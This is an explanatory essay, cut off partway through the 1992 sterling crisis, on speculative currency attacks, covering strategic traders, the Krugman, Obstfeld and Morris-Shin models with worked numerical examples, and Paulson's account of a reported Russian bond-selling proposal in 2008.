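# Speculative currency attacks and reflexive markets: crisis policy against actors who anticipate it

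## Passive hazards, profit-seeking traders and hostile opponents

A speculative attack is a wave of selling by traders who expect a government to stop defending its currency's exchange rate. If the government does stop, the currency falls and the traders buy it back cheaply, as some did in the sterling crisis of September 1992. Before selling, they estimate how much foreign currency the central bank can spend, how long voters will tolerate high interest rates and whether other traders are about to sell. Crisis policy therefore differs from protection against floods or storms, because a measure that would calm a market by surprise may do nothing, or do damage, once traders have planned for it. But a promise of support that everybody believes may work without the government ever having to spend anything.

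### Pegs, reserves, short sales and central bank loans

A government that pegs its currency promises to hold it at a fixed rate, or within a band, against another. If a small country promises ten crowns to the dollar, an importer there can sign a contract in dollars without worrying about the bill in crowns, as long as people believe the promise. Russia had a looser arrangement in 2008. Its central bank bought and sold currency to keep the rouble inside a band against a basket of dollars and euros, according to the news text in Mosler Economics' *Russian Central Bank spent $58 billion backing Ruble (Update1)*.

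A central bank needs reserves to keep such a promise. Reserves are the foreign currency it can sell to support its own. Each time somebody exchanges ten crowns for a dollar with the central bank, the dollar comes out of reserves. Russia's central bank sold $57.5 billion of reserves in September and October 2008 to hold up the rouble, according to Reuters' *UPDATE 1-Russia spending on rouble reached $58 bln in Sept-Oct* (2008).

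In a short sale, a trader borrows something and sells it, planning to buy it back for less later. A trader who expects the crown to fall borrows ten million crowns and sells them for $1 million. If the crown falls to 12.5 to the dollar, ten million crowns cost $800,000. The trader buys them, repays the loan and keeps $200,000, less interest. Somebody who already owns crowns can sell them without borrowing, and this pushes the price down just as much.

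Central bank lending deals with a different weakness, a shortage of cash. A bank may own sound mortgages worth $100 million that pay out over twenty years, and owe $80 million to lenders who can ask for it tomorrow. If they all ask, the bank has to sell its mortgages quickly at a poor price. The central bank can instead lend it the $80 million and take the mortgages as security. The Federal Reserve made such a loan to the insurer AIG in September 2008. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, recalled in the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History* that AIG's insurance businesses looked like good collateral. He thought a loan to the investment bank Lehman Brothers would not have worked without a buyer for the firm.

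### Four questions about a source of harm

Passive hazards, profit-seeking traders and hostile opponents differ in whether they respond to the defence, whether they anticipate it, whether they want the harm they cause, and whether they would stop if their payoffs changed.

An earthquake is a passive hazard, meaning a source of harm that does not respond to the defence against it. Reinforcing a city's bridges does not change where the fault slips. The frequency of past earthquakes is therefore a fair guide to the future, and the city can spend its money where it prevents the most damage.

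A saboteur is an adversary because the aim is to cause damage. A saboteur can read the city's plans and attack whichever bridge the engineers have left weak before they finish. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to divide a limited budget among sites when the threat is chance and when it is a hostile opponent, assuming that protection has a linear effect. Against chance, the best policy is to concentrate spending on the priority sites where it has the largest effect. Against an opponent, it is to spread spending so as to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site. A planner who treats sabotage as a chance hazard therefore leaves a weak site for the saboteur to attack.

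Changing a saboteur's payoffs only sometimes stops the sabotage. The Cold War powers relied on threats of retaliation, but Keohane and Zeckhauser argue that such threats can no longer be the main way to contain enemies who are terrorists.

Currency speculators, like the saboteur, forecast the defence and react to it. They also want the currency to fall, because they profit when it does. But they gain nothing from the bankruptcies and lost jobs that may follow, and they would take the same profit from a devaluation that hurt nobody. One practical test is whether the actor will accept a loss in order to do the damage. An adversary may, but a speculator will not, so a government that makes the trade unprofitable can expect the selling to stop. Speculators therefore belong between passive hazards and adversaries, as strategic actors, meaning people who forecast what others, including the authorities,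 will do and act on the forecast. AI agents that pursue an assigned goal may belong there too.

Speculators who give up on one target may move to another. Paulson compared the hedge funds that bet against Bear Stearns, an investment bank that nearly failed in March 2008, to a pack of wolves that would attack the next bank "if you let them win". A win matters because it shows other traders that the bet can pay. David McCormick, one of Paulson's under secretaries, recalled bank chiefs complaining about predatory hedge funds that April. Bankers whose shares are falling are hardly neutral witnesses, so these accounts are better evidence of how officials saw the funds than of what the funds intended.

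### Risk that a system's own members create

Some sources of harm respond without anticipating anything. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) call a risk exogenous when the shock comes from outside the system, as a storm does, and endogenous when the system itself generates and amplifies the shock. Endogenous risk appears when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

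Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000 and within moments swayed so hard that some pedestrians clung to the rails. The bridge then closed for more than 18 months. Engineers with shaking machines found that sideways vibration at one cycle per second set off the sway. People take about two strides a second, pushing slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so each walker's sideways push also repeats once per second. The push is small, about 25 newtons compared with some 250 newtons downwards. If the people in a crowd walk independently, their sideways pushes cancel out, and the chance that a thousand of them will step together is close to zero.

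Danielsson and Shin put the probability close to one, because when the deck moves, everybody on it adjusts their stance at the same moment. Their joint movement pushes the deck further, people adjust harder, and the sway continues long after the gust of wind that began it. In later tests by Arup, the bridge's engineers, the movement grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then sharply with ten more. The crowd may not have fallen into step, but the argument about feedback requires only that people's efforts to keep their balance increased the sway.

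Danielsson and Shin argue that standard risk-management tools treat a trader like a gambler at a roulette wheel, whose bet cannot affect the spin. They think poker is the better comparison, at least in a crisis. In *Financial Risk Forecasting*, Danielsson adds that carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, but hedging with a futures contract can move the price the hedger is worried about. Some writers on markets use the term "reflexivity" for cases where prices also change the facts that traders' beliefs are about.

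The stock market crash of October 1987 shows the mechanism at work. Many fund managers wanted the protection of a put option, which is a right to sell at a set price, and imitated one by trading. If Π is the price of the put and p the price of the share, the option's delta is

Δ = dΠ/dp,

which is negative and moves towards −1 as the share price falls. To copy the option, a manager keeps a short position of |Δ| shares for each share insured. If a fall in price moves delta from −0.3 to −0.5, the manager must sell another 20 shares for every 100 insured. The rule therefore requires selling after every fall, which does no harm when one small fund follows it. In 1987 about $100 billion followed formal programmes of this kind, around 3% of the value of the market before the crash. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October share prices fell by about 10%. The rules called for some $12 billion of sales,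 but the managers had made only about $4 billion of them, and the rest hung over the market when it opened on Monday the 19th.

These managers wished nobody harm and were not trying to outguess anyone. But a trader who knew their rule could have estimated over the weekend how much selling was still to come, and sold first. By anticipating as well as responding, that trader would have made the fall worse for the managers, who were bound to the rule.

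| Source of harm | Responds to the defence? | Anticipates it? | Wants the harm? | Stops if payoffs change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | No | No | No | No |
| Managers following a selling rule | Yes, through the price | No | No | Only if they drop the rule |
| Currency speculator | Yes | Yes | Wants the price to fall, gains nothing from wider damage | Yes |
| Saboteur | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

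### Paulson's account of a Russian proposal in 2008

Real actors do not always fit one category. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, recommend that a defender state probabilities for what an opponent wants, can do and believes, and for how the opponent reasons. The opponent's goals are easy to specify for a hedge fund but may be the hardest part to specify for a government that owns bonds.

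In 2008 the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed nearly half of the country's $12 trillion of mortgage debt. Investors treated their bonds as if the US government stood behind them, although in law it did not. Foreigners held $1.7 trillion of the securities, according to Henry Paulson, then US Treasury Secretary, and China was the largest foreign holder. UPI's *Paulson ties Russia to Fannie-Freddie plot* (2010) reports Paulson's claim, in his memoir, that Russian officials made a top-level approach to China, suggesting that the two countries sell large amounts of this debt together to force Washington to use its emergency powers to prop the companies up. China declined. Paulson learned of the plan at the Beijing Olympics in August 2008, and his memoir suggests that the approach came after war broke out between Russia and Georgia on 8 August.

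The account is hearsay. In an interview in the BBC's *Russia 'planned Wall Street bear raid'*, Paulson said that a senior person, whom he would not name, had told him of a Russian message to the Chinese. He did not claim to have seen the message. Xinhua's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds* (2010) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman denied any discussion with another country about dumping the bonds, but also said the ministry had not seen the memoir. A diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2010) records the same denial from the same briefing, so it adds no independent evidence. Russian officials also denied the story, according to Reason's *From Russia With Love*. Both governments had reason to deny it whether or not it was true. It is credible that somebody told Paulson this, but it remains unproven that Russia made the proposal.

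Russia certainly reduced its holdings, but it had begun before the war. At the start of 2008 it held about $100 billion of American agency debt, including debt from the Federal Home Loan Banks. By late July its exposure to Fannie and Freddie was below $50 billion, a central bank official said in a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. More than 80% of the original holdings were due to mature within the year, and the bank had not replaced short-term paper as it came due. Steil and Walker write in *The Dangers of Debt* that Russia sold $170 billion during 2008, which is hard to reconcile with a starting position of $100 billion. They put China's sales between June and December at nearly $50 billion, so both countries sold, whether or not they had a pact.

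Russia and China each had ordinary reasons to reduce their holdings of agency debt. Russia's reserves were falling and its main goal was to stabilise its own market, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The central bank flight to safety*. The paper's guess about China is that the leadership had discovered that it held about half a trillion dollars of agency debt and ordered a reduction. Other central banks were leaving the market too. As a group, central banks went from buying about $300 billion of agency debt in 2007 to selling close to $100 billion in 2008, by the estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The central bank panic of 2008*, which likens them to fickle private investors. Russia also did not accept a loss to do damage. Its central bank sold the last of its Fannie and Freddie bonds by the end of January 2009 and reported a profit, according to Interfax. An investor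 would behave this way, although a hostile seller may make money too.

Even if Russia did make the proposal, the stated aim of forcing Washington into a rescue does not establish its motive. A worried bondholder would also want a rescue, because it would make the bonds safe. The BBC presumed instead that Russia wanted to raise the cost to Washington and weaken it. The sales would look the same to traders in either case, and a speculator who had sold the bonds short would add to the pressure. A guarantee would remove a worried bondholder's reason to sell, but it would serve the aim of a government that wanted Washington to bear a large cost. Defending against such a government would require diplomacy, a threat to respond in kind, or preventing one potential opponent from holding so much of the debt.

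Paulson acted before the question of motive was settled. He telephoned Chinese officials regularly to reassure them, obtained emergency powers from Congress, and in September 2008 put both companies into conservatorship, a form of government control. Even with the bonds effectively guaranteed by the government, the extra interest that investors demanded on the companies' mortgage securities stayed high. According to *The central bank flight to safety*, it fell only when the Federal Reserve indicated that it would buy more of the companies' bonds. The Federal Reserve did not need to know why others were selling because it could create the dollars to buy the bonds, whereas a central bank defending a peg has to pay in a foreign currency that it cannot create.

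## How an attack on a fixed exchange rate works

Traders know that a central bank can run out of the dollars it needs to defend a peg. Economists have found it harder to explain when an attack will come. In Paul Krugman's 1979 model, traders attack on a date they can work out from the government's borrowing. In Maurice Obstfeld's work, traders may attack a peg that would otherwise last, simply because they expect one another to. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin then tried to explain where such expectations come from.

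### A bet with little to lose

A trader who borrows $1 million worth of crowns and sells them for dollars gains $200,000, before interest, if the crown falls from 10 per dollar to 12.5, as in the earlier example. If the peg holds, she loses only the cost of borrowing. When crown interest rates are 12 percentage points above dollar rates, that cost is about 1% of the position, or $10,000, a month.

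The trade pays on average if the probability of a devaluation within the month, p, satisfies

p × $200,000 > $10,000,

so she needs only a 5% chance. In general, she needs a probability above c/b, where c is the cost of attacking and b is the gain if the attack succeeds. Traders call this a one-way bet, because nobody expects a government that is short of reserves to raise the value of its currency. The central bank takes the other side of the bet at a fixed price for as long as it defends the peg.

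### Krugman's model: an attack on a predictable date

Some governments make their own pegs unsustainable by having the central bank create money to pay their bills. In *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, Krugman (1979) described how reserves then usually decline gradually until a sudden attack takes everything that is left, well before the gradual decline would have used them up. Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a simpler version of the model in 1984, which Krugman (1999), in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, called "much cleaner" than his own. A version in logarithms gives the date of the attack with little algebra.

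Suppose a country's money stock is 100 billion crowns. The central bank created half of it by lending to the government, which economists call domestic credit, and the other half by buying dollars for its reserves. Domestic credit grows by 10% a year. At the pegged rate, people want to hold only 100 billion crowns, so they exchange each newly created crown for dollars at the central bank. The money stock stays at 100 billion, and reserves fall by as much as domestic credit grows. Without an attack, domestic credit would reach 100 billion and reserves would reach zero after ln 2 / 0.10 = 6.9 years.

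Once the reserves are gone, the whole money stock consists of domestic credit and grows by 10% a year. Prices and the cost of a dollar rise at the same rate, so lenders demand an interest rate 10 percentage points higher. People who hold money then forgo more interest. The assumed semi-elasticity is two years, which means that each extra percentage point of interest reduces the money people want to hold by about 2%. Ten extra points reduce it to e^(−0.2), or 82%, of its former level.

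Traders can use this to calculate the shadow exchange rate, which is the rate at which the crown would trade if they bought all the remaining reserves today. With domestic credit of D billion crowns, it is

10 × (D / 100) × e^(0.2) crowns to the dollar.

| Year | Domestic credit (bn crowns) | Reserves (bn crowns) | Shadow rate (crowns per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 61 | 39 | 7.5 |
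| 4 | 75 | 25 | 9.1 |
| 4.9 | 82 | 18 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 91 | 9 | 11.1 |
| 6.9 | 100 | 0 | 12.2 |

Suppose everybody planned to wait until the reserves ran out in year 6.9. On that day the price of a dollar would jump from 10 crowns to 12.2, and anybody who had bought dollars the day before would gain 22% overnight. Every trader would want to buy a day early. But if they all did that, each would want to buy a day before the others, and so on to ever earlier dates. In *Speculative Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, Drakos follows this reasoning back to the one date at which it stops, when the shadow rate equals the peg. An attack before that date would lose money. In year 4, for example, traders would pay 10 crowns for each dollar, which would be worth 9.1 once the peg was gone.

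The attack therefore comes at

ln(M / D₀) / g − k = 6.9 − 2 = 4.9 years,

where M is the money stock, D₀ is domestic credit at the start, g is its growth rate and k is the semi-elasticity. By then reserves are down to 18 billion crowns, or $1.8 billion. Traders take them all at once, because people now want to hold 18% less money and can still exchange the surplus for dollars at the old price.

Faster credit growth brings the collapse forward and increases the final loss of reserves, as Feenstra and Taylor point out in their textbook. If credit grew by 20% a year in this example, the attack would come after a year and a half and take 33 billion crowns, and if it grew by 35%, the attack would come on the first day.

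Nobody profits from this attack, because the exchange rate does not jump. The traders who buy the last dollars only avoid a loss. The one-way bet pays when the date is uncertain and some people still hold crowns when the peg breaks. *Speculative Attacks and Models of Balance of Payments Crises* (1991), a review from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), extends the basic model to include uncertainty, capital controls, slow-moving prices and policy changes during the crisis.

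The simple model also assumes that the central bank lets the money stock shrink when it sells its reserves. In most real attacks the bank sterilises the sales, buying domestic bonds to put the lost money back. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, called the standard assumption "grossly at odds with actual experience". In the example, if the bank put the 18 billion crowns back, people would have 100 billion crowns when they wanted only 82 billion, and the dollar would jump to 12.2 crowns whenever the attack came. The backward reasoning would then have no date at which to stop, so the peg could not last a day. Since real pegs do last, Flood and colleagues replaced the model with one in which bonds in the two currencies are imperfect substitutes. The December 1994 collapse of the Mexican peso prompted their work.

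Another weak assumption is that the government will spend all its reserves. Central Banking's *Currency crises and foreign reserves* reports on an IMF paper by Piti Disyatat that examines how far a government will run down its reserves, because models in Krugman's tradition set the limit at zero without justifying it. If the central bank in the example refused to let its reserves fall below 20 billion crowns, it would reach that limit after 4.7 years even without an attack, and traders who knew this would attack even earlier.

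The government in Krugman's model follows a rule that traders can work out, as the fund managers of 1987 did. It keeps creating money whatever happens to its reserves and never weighs the peg against other goals. The model therefore fits a government that cannot control its deficit. It does not explain attacks on governments with sound budgets, or why a peg that has looked weak for years falls in a particular week.

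### Obstfeld's model: an attack that succeeds because traders expect it

A government may have plenty of dollars, or be able to borrow them, and still decide that the peg is no longer worth defending. Traders then have to predict the government's decision as well as its reserves, and their own selling can affect that decision. Obstfeld argued in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* that even a peg that could otherwise last indefinitely could break down in this way. Such an attack is self-fulfilling, meaning that it succeeds because enough traders expect it to.

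A simple example has two traders, each with enough crowns to buy 6 units of reserves. Selling crowns costs the seller 1 unit whatever happens. If the central bank runs out of reserves, the crown falls and each trader gains half a unit for every unit of reserves they have bought.

| Central bank's reserves | Neither sells | Only one sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 each | Seller −1, other 0 | −1 each |
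| 10 | 0 each | Seller −1, other 0 | 1.5 each |
| 6 | 0 each | Seller 2, other 0 | 0.5 each |

With reserves of 20, the peg is safe because the two traders together can buy only 12. A trader who sells loses 1 unit, so neither sells. With reserves of 6, the peg collapses because each trader does better by selling than by holding, whatever the other does. A trader who sells alone can buy all the reserves, gain 3 and keep 2 after the cost of 1. If both sell, each gets 3 units of reserves, gains 1.5 and keeps 0.5.

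With reserves of 10, a trader who sells alone buys 6 units, leaves the central bank with 4 and loses the cost of 1. If both sell, they buy 5 units each, break the peg and each keep 1.5. Each trader should therefore do whatever the other is going to do. The peg can survive or collapse with the same reserves, trader wealth and costs. A trader should sell if she thinks the other is more than 40% likely to sell.

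Economists call actions strategic complements when one person's choice of an action makes it more rewarding for others. Selling is a strategic complement at reserves of 10, where the traders can break the peg only together, so the second trader's sale turns the first trader's loss of 1 into a gain of 1.5. At reserves of 6, one trader can break the peg alone. The second trader's sale then has the opposite effect, reducing the first trader's gain from 2 to 0.5, because the two compete for the same reserves.

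The fixed quantity of reserves in this game can also represent the limit of what a government will tolerate. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, links traders' incentives to the discomfort that speculation causes the government, and gives an example in which high unemployment can bring on the crisis. Angeletos (2013), in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, teaches the problem using the example of a government that dislikes both inflation and output below its target. The government chooses after the public has formed its expectations, so it cannot bind itself in advance.

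A numerical case shows how expectations alone can change the government's decision. Suppose that output is 2% below target, that workers demand higher wages if they expect a devaluation, and that each point of expected devaluation lowers output by another point unless the government delivers it. Let e be the devaluation that people expect and d the one that the government chooses. Its loss is

(2 + e − d)² + d²,

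plus a political cost of 5 if it breaks its promise.

If people expect no devaluation, keeping the peg gives the government a loss of 4. The best devaluation, 1%, gives a loss of 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, so the government keeps the peg, as people expected. If people expect a 2% devaluation, keeping the peg gives a loss of 16, because output is 4% below target. Devaluing by 2% gives a loss of 4 + 4 + 5 = 13, so the government devalues, again as people expected. The government prefers the first outcome, but it cannot bring it about by promising to hold the peg, because everyone can see that it would break the promise once they doubted it.

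Obstfeld's model gives a range of conditions under which an attack can happen, but it doesn't explain what changes traders' expectations within that range, so it can't predict when an attack will occur. This gap is serious because pegs can stay in the range for a long time. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, cite estimates that traders could have broken the European currency pegs at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peg perhaps a year before it fell. Obstfeld's model also assumes that every trader knows exactly how strong the peg is and, in each outcome, exactly what the others will do.

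### Morris and Shin's model: slightly different information

Morris and Shin changed one assumption by giving each trader a slightly different private estimate of the strength of the economy. Traders may then all know that a peg is sound without knowing that the others know it, and this small uncertainty removes one of the two outcomes.

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) presents a simplified version. Let θ, the strength of the peg, be the share of traders who must attack to break it. If θ is 0.6, the peg breaks when 60% of them attack. If θ is above 1, the peg survives even if they all attack, and if θ is 0 or below, it falls even if nobody does. For values in between, the peg could either survive or fall if everyone knew θ exactly.

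Suppose instead that each trader's estimate may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Attacking costs a trader $50,000 and brings in $200,000 if it succeeds, so she attacks if she thinks the probability of success is at least 25%.

A trader with an estimate below 0.05 thinks there is at least a 25% chance that θ is below zero and the peg will fall by itself, so she attacks whatever she expects the others to do. The other traders can work out that everybody with an estimate below 0.05 will attack, and that this is enough to break the peg whenever θ is below 0.125. Attacking is then worthwhile for anybody with an estimate below 0.175, so the peg must fall whenever θ is below 0.229. The same reasoning works downwards from high estimates. A trader with an estimate above 1.05 will not attack even if she expects everybody else to, so the peg survives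 whenever θ is above 0.958. Repeating the step lowers that bound to 0.924, and so on.

| Rounds of reasoning | Peg must fall if θ is below | Peg must survive if θ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.924 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.895 |
| 10 | 0.629 | 0.790 |
| 20 | 0.730 | 0.757 |
| Limit | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The range of θ in which either outcome could happen shrinks to a single point, 0.75. The peg falls if θ is below that point and survives if θ is above it.

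The threshold can also be derived directly. Let θ* be the strength at which the peg only just falls, and let x* be the estimate below which traders attack. Two conditions have to hold:

1. When the true strength is θ*, the share of traders with estimates below x* must be just enough to break the peg, so this share equals θ*.
2. A trader whose estimate is exactly x* must be indifferent between attacking and holding. The probability that she assigns to success is therefore c/b.

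Errors are as likely to go one way as the other. The chance that an estimate falls below x* when the truth is θ* therefore equals the chance that the truth is above θ* when the estimate is x*. By the first condition this chance is θ*. By the second it is the probability of failure, 1 − c/b. So

θ* = 1 − c/b.

With c/b = 0.25, the threshold is 0.75, as in the table. The formula does not include the size of the errors, so the threshold is the same even if estimates are wrong by at most 0.001.

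A higher cost of attacking lowers the threshold, so the peg survives in a weaker economy. When a month's borrowing costs the trader $10,000, the threshold is 0.95, and almost any peg that traders can break will fall. At $50,000 the threshold is 0.75, and at $100,000 it is 0.5. The effect is larger than the added cost to any one trader would suggest, because each trader also knows that the higher cost has made the others more cautious. The effect shrinks as the gain from a successful attack grows. Another $10,000 of cost lowers the threshold by 0.05 if success brings $200,000, but by only 0.025 if it brings $400,000. Morris and Shin draw the same conclusion about small taxes on currency trading, which would do most to prevent attacks where a collapse would do the least harm. The formula treats the economy's strength as given, but a government that raises interest rates to punish speculators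 may weaken its economy.

Morris and Shin's 1998 conclusion that direct capital controls would do little when traders have very precise information rests on an algebra error. They infer it from their claim that, in this case, the amount of money traders control has no effect on the threshold. Their formula gives the trader at the cutoff an even chance of success, however many others are needed. But their own condition for a successful attack implies that her chance is one minus the share needed, as in the derivation above. On that basis, if traders' combined resources grow by a fifth, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9 however precise their information is, so capital controls could help.

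The model predicts an abrupt attack when a gradual decline in the economy crosses a threshold. If estimates of the economy's strength are accurate to within 0.01, nobody attacks at a strength of 0.77 and everybody does at 0.74. Small pieces of news can also matter by changing traders' beliefs about one another. Suppose estimates are accurate to within 0.1 and a trader's own estimate is 0.35. She knows that the peg would survive if left alone, and that every other trader knows this too, because their estimates must be at least 0.15. But she cannot be sure that they all know this about each other, since a trader with an estimate of 0.15 has to allow that someone else's is −0.05, too low to be sure the peg would survive. Morris and Shin suggest that rumours of political trouble in Chiapas could have helped to set off the Mexican crisis in this way, even if no investor thought they contained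 real information about the economy. They do not test this interpretation.

The best evidence for a threshold comes from banks. *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) applies the same reasoning to depositors deciding whether to withdraw, and discusses Gary Gorton's study of American banking panics between 1863 and 1914. Gorton found that panics tended to come when a measure of the riskiness of deposits reached a critical level, and took this as evidence against the idea that they were random and self-confirming. Morris and Shin reply that bad conditions and self-confirming beliefs can both contribute to a panic, since depositors run when the news is bad enough, partly because they expect others to run. This is plausible, but it means a correlation between bad conditions and crises cannot show which account is right. A sharper test would be whether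 indicators everybody could see at the time had a larger effect than equally informative ones that came to light later.

### When everybody sees the same information

The single outcome depends on traders relying mainly on private information. Hélène Rey showed in her comment on Morris and Shin's 2001 paper that several outcomes become possible again when public information is precise enough compared with private information. Christian Hellwig's 2002 work on coordination games is the usual reference for the general result.

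Suppose that attacking costs half of what success would bring, so the threshold with private information alone is 0.5. The government also publishes an estimate of the peg's strength, which happens to be 0.5. Private and public errors now follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. There is certain to be a single threshold if

(standard error of private estimates) / (standard error of the public estimate)² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.5.

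If private estimates have a standard error of 0.05 and the public estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the ratio is 1.25 and the threshold is 0.5. If the statistics office cuts the public error to 0.1, the ratio rises to 5 and three thresholds satisfy the conditions, at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. With the lowest threshold, the peg survives almost any attack. With the highest, it falls in almost every case where traders are able to break it. The model does not determine which threshold traders will use.

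The published figure has this effect because it helps each trader guess what the others have seen. Suppose traders attack only if their private estimate is very bad. A trader with such an estimate can compare it with the published 0.5, conclude that most others have probably seen something better, and expect them to hold. So she hesitates too, and attacks remain rare. Now suppose traders attack unless their estimate is excellent. A trader with an excellent estimate will conclude that most others have seen something worse and are about to attack, so she attacks too.

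Public news has a larger effect than its content justifies, even when there is only one threshold. With the less accurate public estimate, a fall in the published figure from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.6. A peg with an unchanged true strength of 0.55 would therefore have survived before the announcement but falls after it.

Rey found it paradoxical that economies with the most accurate public statistics should be the most exposed to self-fulfilling crises. She also pointed out that public information accumulates during a crisis. Once traders see how many people sold yesterday, they can work out how strong the economy was then. If conditions change slowly, they all share a good estimate of its strength today. A peg might therefore have one predictable outcome at the start of a crisis but several possible outcomes later.

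Market prices may have the same effect. Andrew Atkeson, the other commentator on the 2001 paper, noted that currency traders can watch forward exchange rates and option prices, which combine what many people know. If those prices show that a devaluation is coming, traders have no reason to act on their separate estimates, and Morris and Shin's argument fails. If prices do not show it, Morris and Shin need to explain why. Atkeson illustrated the model with a crowd deciding whether to riot, because rioters do not usually base that decision on asset prices. His objection is hard to dismiss for currencies, because the interest rate a trader pays to borrow is itself a market price and will rise when others are selling.

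This complicates the advice in the 1998 paper, which recommended prominent public announcements to restore confidence. Morris and Shin thought that the $40 billion rescue package the Clinton administration announced for Mexico worked more because it was so public than because of its size. An announcement can persuade traders that others will hold the currency, but if they read it as a sign of desperation, its publicity will help them attack together. A government's defence of its currency is this kind of announcement, whatever the government intends.

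### One large trader among many small ones

In the model so far, no trader is big enough to matter alone. During the Asian crisis of 1997, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had a bitter public dispute with the financier George Soros about the influence of large speculators. Corsetti and colleagues examined that influence by adding a single large trader to the model.

If one trader controlled all the money, there would be no need to guess what others would do. That trader could break any peg with a strength below 1, and with precise information would do so. Small traders by themselves break it only below 1 − c/b, because each of them fears being left alone. A market with one large trader and many small ones lies between the two. When everybody has precise information but the large trader's is far better, the threshold is

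θ* = 1 − c/b + λc/b,

where λ is the large trader's share of the total selling power. At the threshold the large trader contributes the whole of λ, while the small traders, who control the remaining 1 − λ, contribute the fraction 1 − c/b of it.

With c/b at 0.25, the threshold depends as follows on the large trader's size and information:

| Large trader's share of selling power | Far better informed than the others | Far worse informed than the others |
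|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.83 |

With the well-informed trader holding a 20% share, small traders now sell when the peg's strength is between 0.75 and 0.80, where they would previously have held back. They sell because they know that a fifth of the market will act together, which makes the attack less likely to fail because too few traders sell. Their own money and costs have not changed. A large trader who knows much less than the others may have no effect, since small traders cannot rely on that trader to attack at the right time.

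These results hold when everybody's information is very precise. With less precise information, the large trader makes the peg more likely to fail at some strengths and may make it less likely to fail at others. Corsetti and colleagues found no support in their simulations for the idea that a large but badly informed trader could make small traders more cautious, but they considered the question open.

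The effect is much greater if the large trader sells first and the small traders can see it. A visible sale adds to the pressure on the peg and gives the small traders a common signal to act on. After the turbulence of 1998, official bodies called for banks and hedge funds to disclose more about their positions. Based on the model, this could backfire if the disclosure arrives while other traders are still deciding, because it would help them coordinate.

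Evidence from the 1990s is inconclusive about how much large traders mattered. A study group of the Financial Stability Forum, an international body of financial authorities, found circumstantial evidence of aggressive trading in 1997 and 1998 but could not agree on whether it had been pivotal in Asia. An earlier IMF study, which covered events only up to late 1997, found that hedge funds followed other investors rather than led them. Shang-Jin Wei and Jungshik Kim found that the positions of large participants helped to predict exchange-rate volatility, but found no consistent evidence that their trades made money. Corsetti and colleagues report that a later study of more crises confirmed this. The lack of consistent evidence of profit weakens the view that well-informed speculators lead the market. It does not weaken the model as a whole, because in the model a large trader can make a peg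 more fragile without knowing more than anyone else.

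## The sterling crisis of September 1992

On 16 September 1992, now known as Black Wednesday, the British government spent about $22 billion defending the pound and gave up the same evening. In Krugman's model, a government stops defending its currency because its reserves have reached zero. Britain stopped for a different reason, since by the end it was selling foreign currency that it had borrowed. Traders were betting on how much economic pain ministers would accept, as they do in Obstfeld's model.

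### Why Britain joined, and why it could not easily raise interest rates

Members of the European Economic Community set up the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) in 1979 to keep their currencies within bands against one another. Britain joined in October 1990 at a central rate of 2.95 German marks (DM) to the pound, with a band of 6% on either side, which put the floor at DM2.7780. When one currency hit its floor against another, both countries' central banks had to buy the weaker currency.

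Ministers joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism mainly to bring down inflation, which stood at 10.9%. They had already tried limits on money growth and an unofficial target against the mark. In *Black Wednesday*, Budd (2005), who was the Treasury's chief economic adviser from 1991 to 1997, calls joining "in a sense, an admission of failure". He argues that membership worked because it forced ministers to keep interest rates high.

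In 1985, shortly before Margaret Thatcher vetoed an earlier plan to join the Exchange Rate Mechanism, Treasury officials warned in a paper that buying sterling "would be of very limited use" if the currency came under pressure, according to OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023).

The other defence was to raise interest rates. Eichengreen and Naef (2021), in *Imported or Home Grown?*, point out that British mortgages had variable rates, so homeowners felt any increase quickly. On a £50,000 loan, a rise of five percentage points cost an extra £2,500 a year. The Conservatives had made home ownership a central promise, and ministers, not the Bank of England, set interest rates.

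Britain was also in recession. Output fell by 1.4% in 1991, and unemployment rose from 1.7 million to 2.8 million while Britain was in the ERM. Germany was spending heavily on reunification, and its central bank, the Bundesbank, kept interest rates high to contain inflation. Britain cut its rate from 15% to 10% between October 1990 and May 1992, but could not cut much below Germany's rate without weakening the pound.

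Traders had already seen how ministers handled this conflict. Britain did not match a German interest rate increase in December 1991 and cut its own rate again the following May. Budd thinks both decisions damaged the policy's credibility. According to the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (November 1992), currency traders were unlikely to find a defensive rate rise credible because it would so clearly have hurt the domestic economy.

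### Calm in the dealing room

On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the steps toward a single European currency. France was to vote on 20 September, and traders expected several countries to devalue if French voters also rejected the treaty. On 26 August, with the pound barely a pfennig above its floor, the Bank of England began buying it openly.

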